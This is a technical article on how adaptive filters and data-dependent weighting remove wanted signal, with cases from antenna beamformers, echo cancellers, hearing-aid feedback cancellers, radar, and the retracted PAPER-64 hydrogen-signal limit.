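Widrow and colleagues measured the effect in 1982, first in a canceller with two weights. The reference was a tone of amplitude 1 at a quarter of the sampling frequency. The step size was 0.0125, which gives a time constant of 40 samples. They stepped the primary input, another tone, through 512 frequencies and measured the output power at each. The formula predicted a notch width of 1.59% of the reference frequency, and they measured 1.62%.

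They then replaced the primary tone with white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies and was uncorrelated with the reference. After averaging 4,096 spectra of the output, they found the notch in the same place. Its measured depth was finite because their spectral analysis could not resolve frequencies finely enough to show its bottom.

Their practical concern was antennas. An adaptive antenna combines the signals from several elements so as to receive a distant transmitter and reject a jammer, a transmitter that deliberately interferes. The simplest version they tested had two elements and worked much like a noise canceller. The jammer was a tone in the middle of the signal's band. The settled weights seemed excellent: at the jammer's frequency, reception in its direction was down by 40 dB, and in the signal's direction it was reasonably flat across the band. But the spectrum of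 the actual output had a notch in it. A response calculated from one set of weights can't reveal the notch, which comes from their continual movement. (Both elements also received the wanted signal, so the output had some distortion from leakage as well.)

They found the same notch in a Frost beamformer, which has a stronger safeguard for the signal. This type of beamformer minimises its output power while holding its gain fixed in one chosen direction, the look direction. Without that constraint, the weights would all shrink to zero, because zero output has the least power. Their beamformer had four antennas with four weights each and a gain of 1 in the look direction.

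The design has an equivalent two-branch form that shows its likeness to a noise canceller. One branch combines the antennas with fixed weights and passes everything from the look direction. The other takes differences between the antennas, as at Westerbork, which removes the wanted signal so that only the jammer reaches the adaptive filter. Although this reference is clean in principle, the jammer makes the adaptive weights fluctuate, and the fluctuations cut a notch in the signal that arrives through the fixed branch.

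When the jammer was a tone, the notch was about twice as wide as the two-weight formula predicts. The formula assumes two reference samples exactly a quarter of a cycle apart. This beamformer's 16 weights did not meet that condition, so Widrow and colleagues regarded the formula as an approximate guide. In a run with a time constant of about 20 samples, the distortion had a quarter of the signal's power, only 6 dB less.

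They also raised the jammer's power from 12.5 to 25 and then to 50, while the signal was white noise with a power of 1. The notch widened with each increase, as the factor C² in the formula implies. A louder reference makes each adjustment larger, so the filter adapts faster and removes more of the signal. Normalised LMS, a common variant, removes this dependence on loudness by dividing each adjustment by the power of the reference samples in the filter. Loudness has the opposite effect on leakage, where louder noise reduces the loss of speech by holding the weights near the right setting.

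In another test, the jammer was a band of noise instead of a pure tone. Its bandwidth was about 5% of its centre frequency, and the time constant was again about 20 samples. The beamformer partly cancelled the signal across the whole band. Widrow and colleagues concluded that the loss matters only when adaptation is fast, and they proposed two remedies, one of which keeps the signal out of the adaptation altogether.

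### A jammer at the signal's own frequency

The same paper describes a way to lose the signal that does not depend on how fast the beamformer adapts. Suppose the wanted signal is a pure tone arriving from the look direction, and a much stronger jammer transmits at exactly the same frequency from another direction. If the signal were absent, the beamformer would reject the jammer. With the signal present, it can reach a lower output power by letting in a little of the jammer to cancel the signal.

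If the jammer has ten times the signal's amplitude, the beamformer passes a tenth of it, timed to be the exact inverse of the signal. The two cancel, so the output power is as low as it can be. The gain in the look direction is still 1, so the constraint holds. The beamformer even appears to be suppressing the jammer, because the jammer is 20 dB weaker than it would be at full gain.

Two tones at exactly the same frequency keep a constant timing relative to each other, so they are generally correlated, even if their transmitters are independent. A linear filter can therefore construct a copy of the wanted signal from a reference that contains none of it. This produces the nonzero cross term from the 1975 argument without any leakage. The weights can settle at fixed values in this case, and a smaller step size would only delay the loss of the wanted signal.

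Real transmitters drift. If their frequencies differ by a tenth of a hertz, their relative timing goes through a full cycle every ten seconds, and the long-run correlation is zero. A very slow filter would leave the signal intact, but one that settles in a tenth of a second would follow the changing timing and cancel the signal almost as completely as before, which is the notch effect again. For a jammer this close in frequency, the correlation that matters in practice is the correlation over the time the filter takes to adapt.

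### When both people speak on a call

The echo canceller used in hands-free calls faces this problem. The loudspeaker plays the distant caller's voice, and the microphone picks it up along with the voice of the person in the room. Without the canceller, the distant caller would hear their own words come back. The echo is the noise here, and the reference is the signal sent to the loudspeaker. Because the device takes this signal before it becomes sound, the voice in the room cannot leak into it.

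Some designs give up the clean reference. In *Why Not Put a Microphone Near the Loudspeaker?*, Zhao and Wang (2025) take the reference from a second microphone beside the loudspeaker, because cheap loudspeakers distort the sound in ways a linear filter can't predict from the electrical signal. That microphone also picks up the voice of the person in the room, which is ordinary leakage, so they suppress the voice in the reference before cancelling.

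While only the distant caller speaks, the output is mostly leftover echo, so the filter can safely adapt fast. This helps it keep up with the echo, which changes whenever someone moves. When both people speak at once (double-talk), the voice in the room also disturbs the filter's weights. The two voices are unrelated over a whole conversation, but a vowel is close to a sum of steady tones for a fraction of a second. During that time, a fast filter can fit brief correlations between the voices and remove some of the voice in the room.

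*Learning Temporal Stabilization for Double-Talk-Robust Delay Estimation in Acoustic Echo Cancellation* (Ma, Wang and Su, 2026) shows that a voice in the room can corrupt an echo canceller's delay estimate when the estimate uses only a short stretch of sound. An echo canceller usually has to estimate the delay of the echo before its filter can model it. The standard method finds the delay at which the loudspeaker signal best matches the microphone signal. With 100-millisecond windows and continuous double-talk (speech in the room and from the loudspeaker at once), the voice in the room produced false matches as strong and sharp as the true one, and the estimate was wrong by more than 25 milliseconds about a quarter of the time. A small neural network reduced that to 2.7% by favouring matches that persisted from one window to the next, since chance matches soon disappear.

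Knowing the delay does not solve the whole problem. Ma and colleagues also tested an adaptive filter that was given the true delay. It reduced the echo by less than 3 dB in 39% of frames (short blocks of sound) when the voice in the room was 15 dB weaker than the echo, and in 73% when the voice was 6 dB stronger. The signals were synthetic and the test left out the later stages of a real canceller, so the trend is more informative than the percentages. The test also did not measure how much of the voice the filter removed.

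Southwell, Ho and Gunawan (2025), in *Sub-band Domain Multi-Hypothesis Acoustic Echo Canceler Based Acoustic Scene Analysis*, observed the loss of speech more directly. Their canceller, developed at Dolby, splits the sound into narrow frequency bands and runs two filters in each. The main filter always adapts fast. The shadow filter adapts fast only while its estimate of the echo is strong compared with its output, so it nearly stops adapting when someone in the room speaks. If one filter's output stays at least 10 dB weaker than the other's, the canceller copies the better filter's weights into the worse one. The shadow filter's output has to stay weaker for only two frames, about 21 milliseconds, but the main filter's has to stay weaker for five.

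The test device was playing music when someone began to talk. At first the main filter's output became weaker than the shadow filter's, because the main filter was cancelling some of the speech. But its weights had adapted to a brief moment, and the shadow filter soon did better. The canceller copied the shadow filter's weights to the main filter in several bands, and was back to normal about five seconds after the speech began.

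The longer wait before copying from the main filter helps protect the shadow filter from a brief success of this kind. The listener is less protected, because the canceller compares the main filter's output, the shadow filter's output and the untouched microphone signal in each band, and sends out the one with the least power. At the start of double-talk, this rule favours the main filter's output because speech has been removed from it. Southwell and colleagues used the competition between the filters to recognise events in the room, and did not report how much speech was lost.

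A neural network can also control the speed of adaptation. In *A Lightweight Hybrid Framework for Acoustic Echo Cancellation and Suppression*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Tencent trained one to choose the step size for every frame, along with a factor that shrinks the filter's old weights. They made the training recordings by mixing speech, echo and noise on a computer, so they knew the true speech. The filter still adapts from its own output, speech included, but the network that sets its speed was trained on the difference between the output and the true speech.

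Using a network only to control the filter improved the signal-to-noise ratio modestly. On simulated recordings, the ratio, measured so that overall loudness doesn't matter, was 1.00 dB before processing, 1.35 dB after normalised LMS and 2.57 dB when the network controlled the filter. It reached 13.92 dB when a larger network also suppressed the echo left after the filter. The reference doesn't guarantee that this second stage will keep the speech, and designs differ in how much they keep. In an example recording, an earlier combination of normalised LMS and a neural network preserved speech poorly above 2 kHz, while the new system kept more of it.

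## Hearing aids: when the reference is the canceller's own output

A hearing aid's loudspeaker plays the sound that its own microphone picked up a few milliseconds earlier. If a canceller uses that loudspeaker signal as its reference, the reference is almost entirely the desired signal. An echo canceller has a clean reference because its loudspeaker plays the voice of someone far away.

Hearing aids need a canceller because they whistle. Some of the amplified sound escapes from the ear canal, through gaps around the earpiece or through a vent, and reaches the microphone again. (Many aids have a vent because a sealed ear makes the wearer's own voice sound boomy.) Suppose the aid amplifies by 30 dB and the sound loses 32 dB on its way back. Each trip round the loop leaves the sound 2 dB weaker, so it dies away. If the wearer then holds a phone to the ear, the phone reflects more sound towards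 the microphone and the loss might drop to 28 dB. Each trip now adds 2 dB. At 10 milliseconds per trip, the sound grows by 200 dB a second, so the aid reaches its loudest output almost at once and howls. In an article sponsored by the manufacturer Widex, Balling, Vormann and colleagues (2025, *Widex Allure*) report that the howl is typically between 1.5 and 6 kHz and that its triggers include hat brims, hugs and chewing.

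Turning the aid down stops the whistle, but the wearer then hears less. A feedback canceller instead uses the loudspeaker signal to predict the sound that returns to the microphone, and subtracts it. Moore's review *Hearing Aids* (2026) describes the usual two-stage design. One stage uses the path from loudspeaker to microphone as measured when the aid is fitted. The other adapts to later changes in that path, and it is the stage that can remove wanted sound.

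### The bias in the loop

Let s be the sound the wearer wants to hear, m the microphone signal and u the loudspeaker signal. F describes what happens to the sound on its way from the loudspeaker back to the microphone, and F̂ is the canceller's estimate of F. G is the aid's amplification, which includes a delay of D samples. Then

m = s + F u

e = m − F̂ u = s + (F − F̂) u

u = G e

In the terms used so far, m is the primary input, u is the reference, F̂ is the adaptive filter and e is the output. If F̂ equals F, the feedback is cancelled and e equals s. Otherwise, some sound still travels round the loop through the difference F − F̂. The aid is guaranteed to be stable if |G(F − F̂)| < 1 at every frequency, so a better estimate of F allows more amplification.

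With a single weight, the average squared output is E[(s + (F − F̂)u)²]. Setting its slope to zero gives F̂ = F + E[us]/E[u²]. With many weights, u becomes the list of recent loudspeaker samples in the filter, and the result is

F̂ = F + E[uu′]⁻¹ E[us]

The first term is the correct filter. The second is a bias, the filter that best predicts the wanted sound from the loudspeaker signal. The canceller subtracts that prediction along with the feedback. *Feedback Cancellation in Hearing Aids* (Spriet, Moonen and Proudler) cites a 2000 analysis by Siqueira and Alwan for this bias. *A Phase Synthesizer for Decorrelation to Improve Acoustic Feedback Cancellation* (Linhard and Bulling, 2025) starts from the same formula for systems that amplify speech inside a car.

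In a cockpit, the correlation between the speech s and the reference u depends on where the microphones are. A hearing aid creates this correlation in normal operation, because it plays s through its loudspeaker. The adjustment rule finds the right filter only if s and u are uncorrelated. Any system that shapes its own future inputs can create a dependence that its training rule assumes is absent. For example, a reinforcement-learning policy can do this because it changes the data it learns from.

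In a two-microphone canceller, loud noise in the reference keeps the weights near the right setting. A hearing aid lacks this protection because its reference contains no independent noise. Its only protection is that the desired signal s may have changed by the time its delayed copy comes out of the loudspeaker.

If the canceller starts with the correct weights, the loudspeaker plays G times the sound from D samples earlier. The bias for one weight is then c/G, where c is the correlation coefficient between s and that earlier sound. The canceller therefore subtracts c/G times the loudspeaker signal, which equals c times the earlier sound. G cancels out, so turning the aid down doesn't reduce the loss.

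That subtraction changes the output, which changes the reference, so the filter adapts again. It settles when the output is uncorrelated with every reference sample in the filter. Those samples are amplified past outputs, so the output must be uncorrelated with its own past values, starting D samples back. With enough weights, the filter leaves only the part of s that no linear filter could predict from sound at least D samples old. *The Combination of Several Decorrelation Methods to Improve Acoustic Feedback Cancellation* (2026) calls this effect whitening and warns that it cancels periodic voiced speech in particular.

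### Which sounds are at risk

The canceller can predict a steady tone from its delayed copy, but not a hiss. Speech lies in between. Linhard and Bulling measured how predictable it is by using an adaptive filter to predict a recording of a man's voice from a delayed copy of itself, which is the task the bias term performs. For a sentence with a typical mix of speech sounds, a delay of only a few samples reduced the benefit of prediction to nearly 0 dB. For five German vowels joined together, each held for about a second, prediction still removed about 10 dB at a delay of 64 samples, or 4 milliseconds, leaving a tenth of the power.

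The canceller therefore leaves ordinary conversation mostly intact, because people rarely hold a vowel for a second, but singers and flautists do hold notes that long. According to the abstract of *Unbiased adaptive feedback cancellation in hearing aids by closed-loop identification*, the standard method tends to cancel alarms as well as music.

### Entrainment

Besides weakening a tone, the canceller can make the aid unstable. If it cuts a tone to a tenth of its amplitude, the sound returning through the error F − F̂ must cancel the other nine tenths, so it must be nine times as strong as the output that produced it. The aid is certain to be stable when this ratio is below 1. At nine, it may start to howl at a nearby frequency. When the tone stops, F̂ is still wrong, and the aid can go on ringing until the filter readjusts. Engineers call these artefacts entrainment. Wearers may hear an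 extra tone, a tone that outlasts the original or a warble.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Feedback Cancellers in Hearing Aids* (The Hearing Review, about 2006) reports measurements by three employees of the manufacturer Starkey. They put behind-the-ear aids from six manufacturers on a manikin with a microphone in its ear canal and played each one the same sounds, including opera, a flute, a hair dryer, a car horn, a child's voice and a pure tone at 4 kHz. They recorded each aid with its canceller on and off, then rated the difference by how loud and shrill it would seem to a listener. All the aids amplified by 25 dB, at least 5 dB below the gain at which they would have howled without a canceller. None of them needed the canceller, so any audible difference was a side effect.

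Three of the six had objectionable entrainment. Two became unstable during the pure tone and oscillated loudly, at a gain where they would have been silent with the canceller off. Another aid's sound lingered for a quarter of a second after the input stopped. The aid with the lowest score had a canceller that apparently didn't adapt at all, so it also couldn't follow a change such as a phone approaching the ear. Starkey's own aid did best overall, and each result came from a single recording, so the ranking deserves less trust than the finding that entrainment was common in aids on sale.

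An independent comparison from the same period, Freed and Soli's *An Objective Procedure for Evaluation of Adaptive Antifeedback Algorithms in Hearing Aids* (2006), supports the main point. It tested nine algorithms on a manikin. Those that controlled feedback without cancelling it handled tones better, but were more likely to reduce amplification at some frequencies. Special music modes improved the response to tones but sometimes worsened other aspects of performance.

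Cancellers have improved since then. Moore gives current ones 7 out of 10 and says their artefacts are usually brief and not very noticeable in speech. The artefacts can be more noticeable in music, where steady tones may warble, disappear or leave an "after tone". A common recommendation for music is still to weaken the feedback canceller or switch it off.

It is hard to tell how much entrainment contributes to wearers' complaints. *Using Hearing Aids for Music* (Greasley, Beeston and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,507 hearing-aid users in Britain between 2016 and 2018. Distortion and poor sound quality were the most common complaints about music, and the most common remedy for distortion was to take the aids out. But music often overloads an aid's electronics, which also causes distortion, and the survey could not separate this from entrainment.

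### Breaking the correlation

The bias disappears if E[us] is zero, so most remedies make the loudspeaker signal less like the sound arriving at the microphone.

The simplest remedy for the bias is a longer delay. Linhard and Bulling's sentence shows why this works for speech, and their vowels show why it doesn't work for a held note. A longer delay also causes a problem in vented aids, where the wearer hears the direct and delayed sounds together. The two sounds reinforce each other at some frequencies and cancel at others. Moore explains that a 5-millisecond delay puts peaks at every multiple of 200 Hz and makes the sound seem coloured. One manufacturer has cut the delay to half a millisecond, which moves the peaks to 2 kHz and above, where the aid is usually much louder than the direct sound. But the shorter delay also makes the loudspeaker signal more like the sound arriving at the microphone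 at that moment, which makes the bias worse.

Another remedy is to shift the frequency of the amplified sound. If the aid plays everything 10 Hz higher, a 2,000 Hz tone comes out at 2,010 Hz and is no longer correlated with the original. A fast filter can still track the 10 Hz difference and cancel the tone, as it did with the turbine whine, so the shift protects the tone only if the filter adapts slowly. However, a slow filter takes longer to respond when the user raises a phone to the ear.

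Listeners hardly notice such a shift at high frequencies when they hear only the shifted sound. But when unshifted sound also comes in through the vent, the two beat against each other and a steady tone warbles. Balling and colleagues describe how Widex's 2025 aids limit this. The shift is 11 Hz, rising to 22 Hz when the aid is close to howling. It is never applied below 850 Hz and always applied above 2.7 kHz. In between, its use depends on the risk of feedback and the loudness of the direct sound. In the company's listening test, on average 84% of 25 hearing-aid users preferred music recorded through this aid to music recorded through four competitors' aids. The test compared whole hearing aids, so it doesn't show how much the frequency shift contributed.

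Linhard and Bulling instead varied the delay by up to a millisecond or two in each direction once a second, like a singer's vibrato. In a simulated car with a loop gain of 30 dB, the canceller became unstable after about ten seconds without any such change. It kept working with the vibrato, and also with an older combination of frequency shift and faster modulation. Software that predicts listeners' ratings on a five-point scale scored the strongest settings below 4, the score for a change that is perceptible but not annoying. These results come from one man reading one text.

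A designer can also add faint noise to the loudspeaker signal. Because the noise is unrelated to s, a filter that learns from it alone has no bias. But the wearer hears the noise, and if it is too faint to bother anyone, the filter has little to learn from. *Evaluation of feedback-reduction algorithms for hearing aids* compared a canceller that adapted continuously without added noise with two that played noise only when they detected howling or quiet. The continuous one allowed 8.5 dB of extra amplification and the other two about 5 dB. A biased estimate that is always up to date can evidently be more useful than a less biased one that is often out of date, at least for preventing howling.

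### Whitening the signals before adapting

The most common remedy in research, the prediction-error method, changes the signals the filter learns from without altering the sound the wearer hears. Over a short stretch, each sample of speech is roughly a weighted sum of the samples just before it, plus a part they don't predict. The method estimates those weights and uses them to remove the predictable part from both the microphone and loudspeaker signals. The canceller adapts on what is left, where s is close to white noise and so hardly correlated with its delayed copy. It then applies the resulting F̂ to the original signals.

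But feedback also makes each sample depend on earlier ones. Spriet, Proudler and colleagues (2005), in *Adaptive feedback cancellation in hearing aids with linear prediction*, showed that the effects of speech and feedback generally can't be separated from inside the loop, but that a delay in the amplifier can make this possible. According to their earlier paper, the delay must be at least as long as the speech model. Any dependence on very recent samples must then come from the speech, because feedback can't have arrived yet. The method attributes dependence on older samples to feedback. In a simulation, this worked nearly as well as knowing the speech model in advance, but the "speech" was noise generated with exactly the kind of model the method assumes.

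Real voices violate that assumption. A model of 20 samples at 16,000 samples a second covers 1.25 milliseconds, while a deep voice repeats about every 10 milliseconds. The model is too short to capture that repetition, so the canceller can still treat it as feedback. *Identifiability Conditions for Acoustic Feedback Cancellation* (2025) re-examines when the method gives the right answer, two decades after the first proofs.

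Voit and Doclo (2026), in *In-the-Loop Training of Deep Feedback Cancellation for Hearing Aids*, measured how well whitening works on recorded speech. They simulated 616 feedback paths measured in real devices and changed the path abruptly halfway through each 15-second test. The table gives the average gain remaining round the loop in decibels, and the aid may howl when this gain is above zero.

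| Method | −5 to 0 dB before cancelling | 0 to 5 dB | 5 to 10 dB | 10 to 15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised LMS | −3.0 | −2.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 |
| Normalised LMS with whitening | −6.0 | −4.3 | −1.6 | 2.2 |
| Neural network trained outside the loop | −12.2 | −8.9 | −3.2 | 4.1 |
| Neural network trained inside the loop | −9.9 | −6.8 | −3.5 | −0.7 |

Whitening helped at every level, but by less than 1 dB at the highest, partly because it was slow to settle. Given enough time, it gave the best result of all the methods at the highest gains.

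The networks estimate F directly from short stretches of sound. During training, the researchers knew the true F and scored each network on how far its estimate was from it. The score did not include output power, so removing speech did not improve it.

The loop still caused trouble for the network trained outside it. Its training recordings came from simulated aids without a canceller, which had to be kept quiet enough not to howl. In use, the network's own errors changed the sound going round the loop, and at the highest gains it did worse than plain LMS. Voit and Doclo trained the other network with its output feeding back into its input, including at gains that made the aid howl. This reduced performance by 2 dB at low gains, but the network was the only method whose average stayed below zero at the highest gains. They tested only speech and did not measure sound quality, so it is unknown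 whether such a network would preserve the sound of a flute or an alarm.

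## Signal lost by fitting to too little data

Even a reference unrelated to the wanted signal resembles it by chance over a short stretch, so fast LMS removes some of the signal. Fitting one fixed filter to a short record causes the same loss, and in this case a simple formula gives the average loss.

### How much a chance fit removes

Suppose a record contains N samples of a wanted signal s with power S. The signal is white, meaning that each sample is unrelated to the others. The reference x has nothing to do with it, so the right weight is zero. Least squares, which finds the weight that gives the smallest total squared output over the record, instead gives

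w = Σsx / Σx²

This is the one-weight Wiener formula with sums over the record in place of true averages. Subtracting wx lowers the total squared output by

(Σsx)² / Σx²

The average size of this reduction can be found by expanding (Σsx)². Products of two different samples of s average to zero because s is white. Each remaining term averages S times the square of one reference sample, so the terms sum to S Σx² on average. Dividing by Σx² gives an average reduction of S. The record's total was NS, so one weight removes a fraction 1/N of the signal on average, regardless of how loud the reference is.

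With p weights, the p reference signals can be recombined into p new ones that are exactly uncorrelated with one another over the record. This doesn't change what the filter can produce. Each new signal removes S on average, so the filter removes a fraction

p / N

of the wanted signal's power. With 20 weights and 100 samples, that is 20%, or about 1 dB. With 1,000 samples it is 2%. With only 20 samples it is everything, because 20 weights can match any 20 numbers exactly. The result is the same if the recording also contains noise that the filter can cancel, since least squares then finds the correct weights plus the same chance error.

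This loss hardly matters for most audio. A filter with 50 weights fitted to one second of sound at 8,000 samples a second would remove 0.6% of a white signal. The loss becomes serious when data are scarce, or when neighbouring samples are so alike that a long record contains few independent ones.

The 1975 equation splits the output power into the wanted signal, the residual noise and a cross term. Let the signal's power be 100, with p = 20 and N = 100. The chance error in the weights produces residual noise with a power of 20. The cross term is −40, because the filter has fitted that residual to cancel part of the signal. The total is 100 + 20 − 40 = 80, which accounts for the missing 20%. Anyone who assumed that the cross term was zero because the signal and reference are unrelated would wrongly conclude that the signal was intact.

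If the engineer applied the same weights to a new record, the cross term would average zero. The filter would then remove none of the signal on average, but its errors would add noise with a power somewhat above 20.

Allen, Hua and Ottewill, in *Automatic cross-talk removal from multi-channel data*, worked out the one-coefficient case for a prototype gravitational-wave detector at Caltech. The detector measured tiny movements of suspended masses, and other sensors recorded disturbances such as magnetic fields and ground motion. The method divided the data into narrow bands of 128 frequency components and fitted one coefficient per sensor in each band. With a magnetometer alone, the method made the low-frequency output about six times smaller. But a sensor with no connection to the detector would still remove 1/128 of the power on average, a loss of almost 1% that they called "clearly unacceptable".

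Their remedy was to ignore a sensor in any band where its correlation with the detector is too weak to be significant. They suggest a threshold of ten times the chance average, which here is about 8% of the band's power. If both channels are random noise, the correlation would exceed that threshold in roughly one band in 30,000. However, real contamination below the threshold stays in the data.

### PAPER-64 and the signal from early hydrogen

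The best-documented case of this kind of loss comes from radio astronomy. Hydrogen atoms emit faint radio waves with a wavelength of 21 cm. During the universe's first billion years, radiation from the first stars and galaxies broke up the hydrogen atoms between them, a process called reionization. Astronomers hope to follow this process through patches of brighter and fainter 21 cm emission. The expansion of the universe has since stretched these waves, so those from a redshift of 8.4 arrive at 9.4 times their original wavelength, or a frequency of about 151 MHz.

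The Milky Way and other galaxies also emit radio waves at these frequencies, and this emission, called the foreground, is ten thousand to a hundred thousand times brighter than the hydrogen signal. The foreground varies smoothly with frequency, whereas the hydrogen signal changes from one frequency channel to the next. Astronomers can use this difference to try to separate them.

PAPER-64, an array of 64 antennas in South Africa's Karoo desert, observed for 135 nights between November 2012 and March 2013. *PAPER-64 Constraints on Reionization* (Ali, Parsons and colleagues, 2015) did not report a detection of the hydrogen signal, but reported that its fluctuations at redshift 8.4 could be no stronger than (22.4 mK)². Radio astronomers express brightness as a temperature, here in thousandths of a degree, and square it to get a power. The best previous limit, from a 32-antenna version of PAPER,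 was (41 mK)².

An upper limit is especially vulnerable to signal loss. If an analysis removes 99% of the signal and nobody corrects for it, the limit is a hundred times too low and rules out signals that may well exist. A tighter limit also looks like a better result. Most of the error came from Ali and colleagues' new method of weighting the data. They had listed it among the four main advances behind the improvement and said that they had carefully calibrated its signal loss.

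### Weighting the data by itself

The method starts from a covariance matrix, C, which describes how strongly each pair of frequency channels varies together. Multiplying the data by the matrix's inverse, C⁻¹, weakens strong patterns across the channels, the strongest of which are mostly foreground.

This is closely related to noise cancelling. For each channel, multiplying by C⁻¹ subtracts the best prediction of that channel based on all the others, then divides the remainder by its power. Each channel in turn is the primary input, with the others as references.

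The method gives an unbiased estimate of the hydrogen signal's power when it uses the true covariance. The PAPER team did not know the true covariance, so they estimated it by averaging over time in the same data they then weighted.

In *Characterizing Signal Loss in the 21 cm Reionization Power Spectrum*, Cheng, Parsons and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this loss with a toy model. Their artificial data had 100 time samples and 20 frequency channels, with a smooth wave representing the foreground and random noise representing the hydrogen signal. Weighting by the covariance of these data removed the foreground, and the remaining signal kept its shape but was slightly too weak.

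The 20 channels contain 20 independent patterns of variation. The foreground pattern is so much stronger than the rest that it can be identified accurately even from a short record. The other 19 consist of the signal and have similar true strengths. In a short record, some of them are stronger by chance, and the weighting turns those down, so it suppresses the signal where it happens to be strong.

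Cheng and colleagues then averaged the artificial data in groups of four, which left 25 independent times. The signal loss became much larger and the estimate more scattered. A covariance estimated from fewer samples depends more on random fluctuations in those samples. If the method is viewed as a noise canceller, each channel has 19 references, so the ratio of references to samples, p/N, rises from 19/100 to 19/25. This ratio predicts the direction of the effect but not the size of the loss in the toy model, because the method also divides by the remaining power and then rescales the result, assuming that the weights don't depend on the data.

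They chose this averaging to imitate a step in the real analysis. The sky drifted over PAPER's fixed antennas, and the software averaged the data over time to match the drift. This reduced the random noise but left few independent samples. Each original sample covered 43 seconds. After the filter that Cheng and colleagues used, an independent sample covered more than an hour, so about eight hours of sky gave only about eight independent samples for some 20 channels. The formula p/N can't estimate the loss in that case because it would give a figure above 100%.

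Small changes to the covariance prevented the signal loss in the toy model. One was to turn down only the strongest pattern, and another was to add a constant to the diagonal, which makes the weights depend less on the particular data. Keeping only the diagonal also prevented the loss, but it left the foreground in place because it discarded the information about how channels vary together.

On the real PAPER data, the best compromise was to down-weight about three patterns, which gave only a slightly better limit than no weighting. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected for the lost signal, the full weighting gave a worse limit than no weighting.

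They also suggest estimating the covariance from similar but separate data, such as other pairs of antennas, much like the held-out fitting in some planet searches. The analysis of the 32-antenna array had done this, so it was probably less affected, although its error bars were also suspect.

### Why the injection test missed the loss

The 2015 team knew that its weighting could remove signal and tested for this by injection. In this common method, researchers add an artificial signal of known strength and measure how much survives. The team added a mock hydrogen signal e to the real data x and calculated new weights from the sum. The output power then has one part from the data alone, one from the mock signal alone, and a cross term that involves both.

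To estimate the loss, they compared the injected power with the part from the mock signal alone. They left out the cross term because the mock signal was independent of the data, so the product of the two should average to zero. By this measure, the loss was under 2%.

The product averages to zero if the weights are fixed. But these weights were computed from x + e, so they depended on the chance correlations between the two. After weighting, x and e were negatively correlated. When the injected signal was about as strong as the data, the cross term nearly cancelled the mock signal's own term. The real output therefore contained hardly any trace of a signal that the test had recorded as almost intact. The 1975 argument fails in a fast canceller for the same reason.

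Cheng and colleagues repeated the test using the total output. They injected signals at 50 strengths, with 20 random versions of each, and worked out which true strengths were compatible with the power PAPER had measured. In their units, a measured value of 10⁵ corresponded to an upper limit of about 10⁹, so the weighting had reduced the signal's power by a factor of about 10,000. They say the original estimate of the loss was too low by a factor of more than 1,000.

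Two other mistakes made the error harder to notice. Ali and colleagues estimated their error bars by repeatedly drawing random samples of about 700 values from the data, as if all the values were independent, which made the error bars too small by a factor of about two in mK. They also underestimated the noise expected from the receivers and the sky by a factor of about three, so the small error bars appeared to agree with it. Cheng and colleagues say that the faulty limit might have been easier to catch without these mistakes.

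### The retraction and the limits since

In a 2018 erratum, Ali and colleagues retracted the limit and said that the analysis had removed about 99.99% of the signal. They also withdrew the conclusion that something, probably X-rays from early sources, had already warmed the hydrogen by redshift 8.4. That conclusion had relied on the original limit, because very cold gas would have produced a signal stronger than the limit allowed. The revised limits were too weak to constrain the gas temperature much.

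*A simplified, lossless re-analysis of PAPER-64* (Kolopanis, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) reports the replacement limit. The re-analysis used mostly new software and left out the covariance weighting, the foreground filter and the original time filter. Near the original redshift, the new limit was (200 mK)², about nine times higher in temperature and 80 times higher in power than the original. The limit rose by much less than the ten-thousandfold signal loss because it came from a new analysis, which suppresses less foreground but avoids the steps known to remove signal, rather than from a correction to the old result. Such a correction would also have required assumptions about the hydrogen signal, since an injection test measures only the loss of the signal that researchers choose to inject.

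PAPER's successor, the Hydrogen Epoch of Reionization Array (HERA), stands in the same region of South Africa. In 2023 it used 94 nights of data to reach a limit of 457 mK², or about (21.4 mK)², at redshift 7.9. It took eight years for a valid limit to reach the level of PAPER's retracted one. *First Results from HERA Phase II* (Abdurashidova, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that extensive simulations supported the HERA limits, and that the team had found small sources of signal loss and corrected for them. The limits rule out models in which the hydrogen stayed cold during reionization, so later data supported the kind of conclusion that the PAPER team had to withdraw.

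| Published | Telescope | Redshift | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | PAPER-64 (retracted 2018) | 8.4 | (22.4 mK)² |
| 2019 | PAPER-64, new analysis | 8.37 | (200 mK)² |
| 2023 | HERA | 7.9 | (21.4 mK)² |
| 2025 | HERA, upgraded | 7.05 | (42 mK)² |
| 2026 | Murchison Widefield Array | 8.2 | (173 mK)² |

The 2025 limit comes from only two weeks of observations with HERA's new receivers. Abdurashidova and colleagues describe the 2023 limits as still the deepest from any telescope at redshifts 8 and 10. In October 2026, *When precise inference is wrong* still used both sets of HERA limits as its data. The latest limit from the Murchison Widefield Array in Australia is that telescope's tightest, but is still about a thousand times above theoretical predictions (Sarkar, Elahi and colleagues, 2026, *The Tracking Tapered Gridded Estimator for the 21-cm power spectrum*).

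*Detectability of 21-cm Power Spectra from the Epoch of Reionization* (2026) compares four telescopes and treats all their results as upper limits, not detections. The MeerKAT telescope directly detected 21 cm emission in 2026, but Xinhua's *MeerKAT in South Africa directly detects faint hydrogen signal from distant universe* (2026) reports that those waves had travelled for only four to five billion years, so they left their source long after reionization.

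### Targets in radar training data

Adaptive radar also calculates its weights from a covariance that may include the signal it is meant to detect. Its antennas receive echoes from a target together with interference, such as jamming or reflections from the ground. The standard method, sample matrix inversion, estimates the covariance between antennas from a stretch of recorded data, called the training data, and multiplies the inverse of that estimate by a steering vector. The steering vector describes how an echo from the chosen direction should appear at each antenna, and it protects such echoes from cancellation, much as the Frost beamformer's fixed gain does.

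This protection depends on accurate calibration. If one antenna is slightly more sensitive than its calibration indicates, a real echo doesn't quite match the steering vector. *Training and signal cancellation in adaptive radar* (1996) explains that the array then cancels the target as if it were interference. *Signal cancellation effects in adaptive radar mountaintop data-set* (1996) found this in real radar recordings, the Mountaintop data. The target disappeared when it was included in the training data, and the paper attributes the loss to the steering-vector mismatch.

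A calibration error acts like leakage because it leaves some of the target in the combinations of antenna signals that should contain only interference. A strong target therefore loses a larger fraction of its amplitude than a weak one. In the earlier one-weight model, a 5% leak removes about 5% of the target's amplitude when the target is as powerful as the interference, and more than half when it is 400 times as powerful. With a short training record, chance correlations between the target and the interference also distort the weights, so both losses can occur together. More training data reduces the loss from chance correlations but would not prevent the loss from calibration error.

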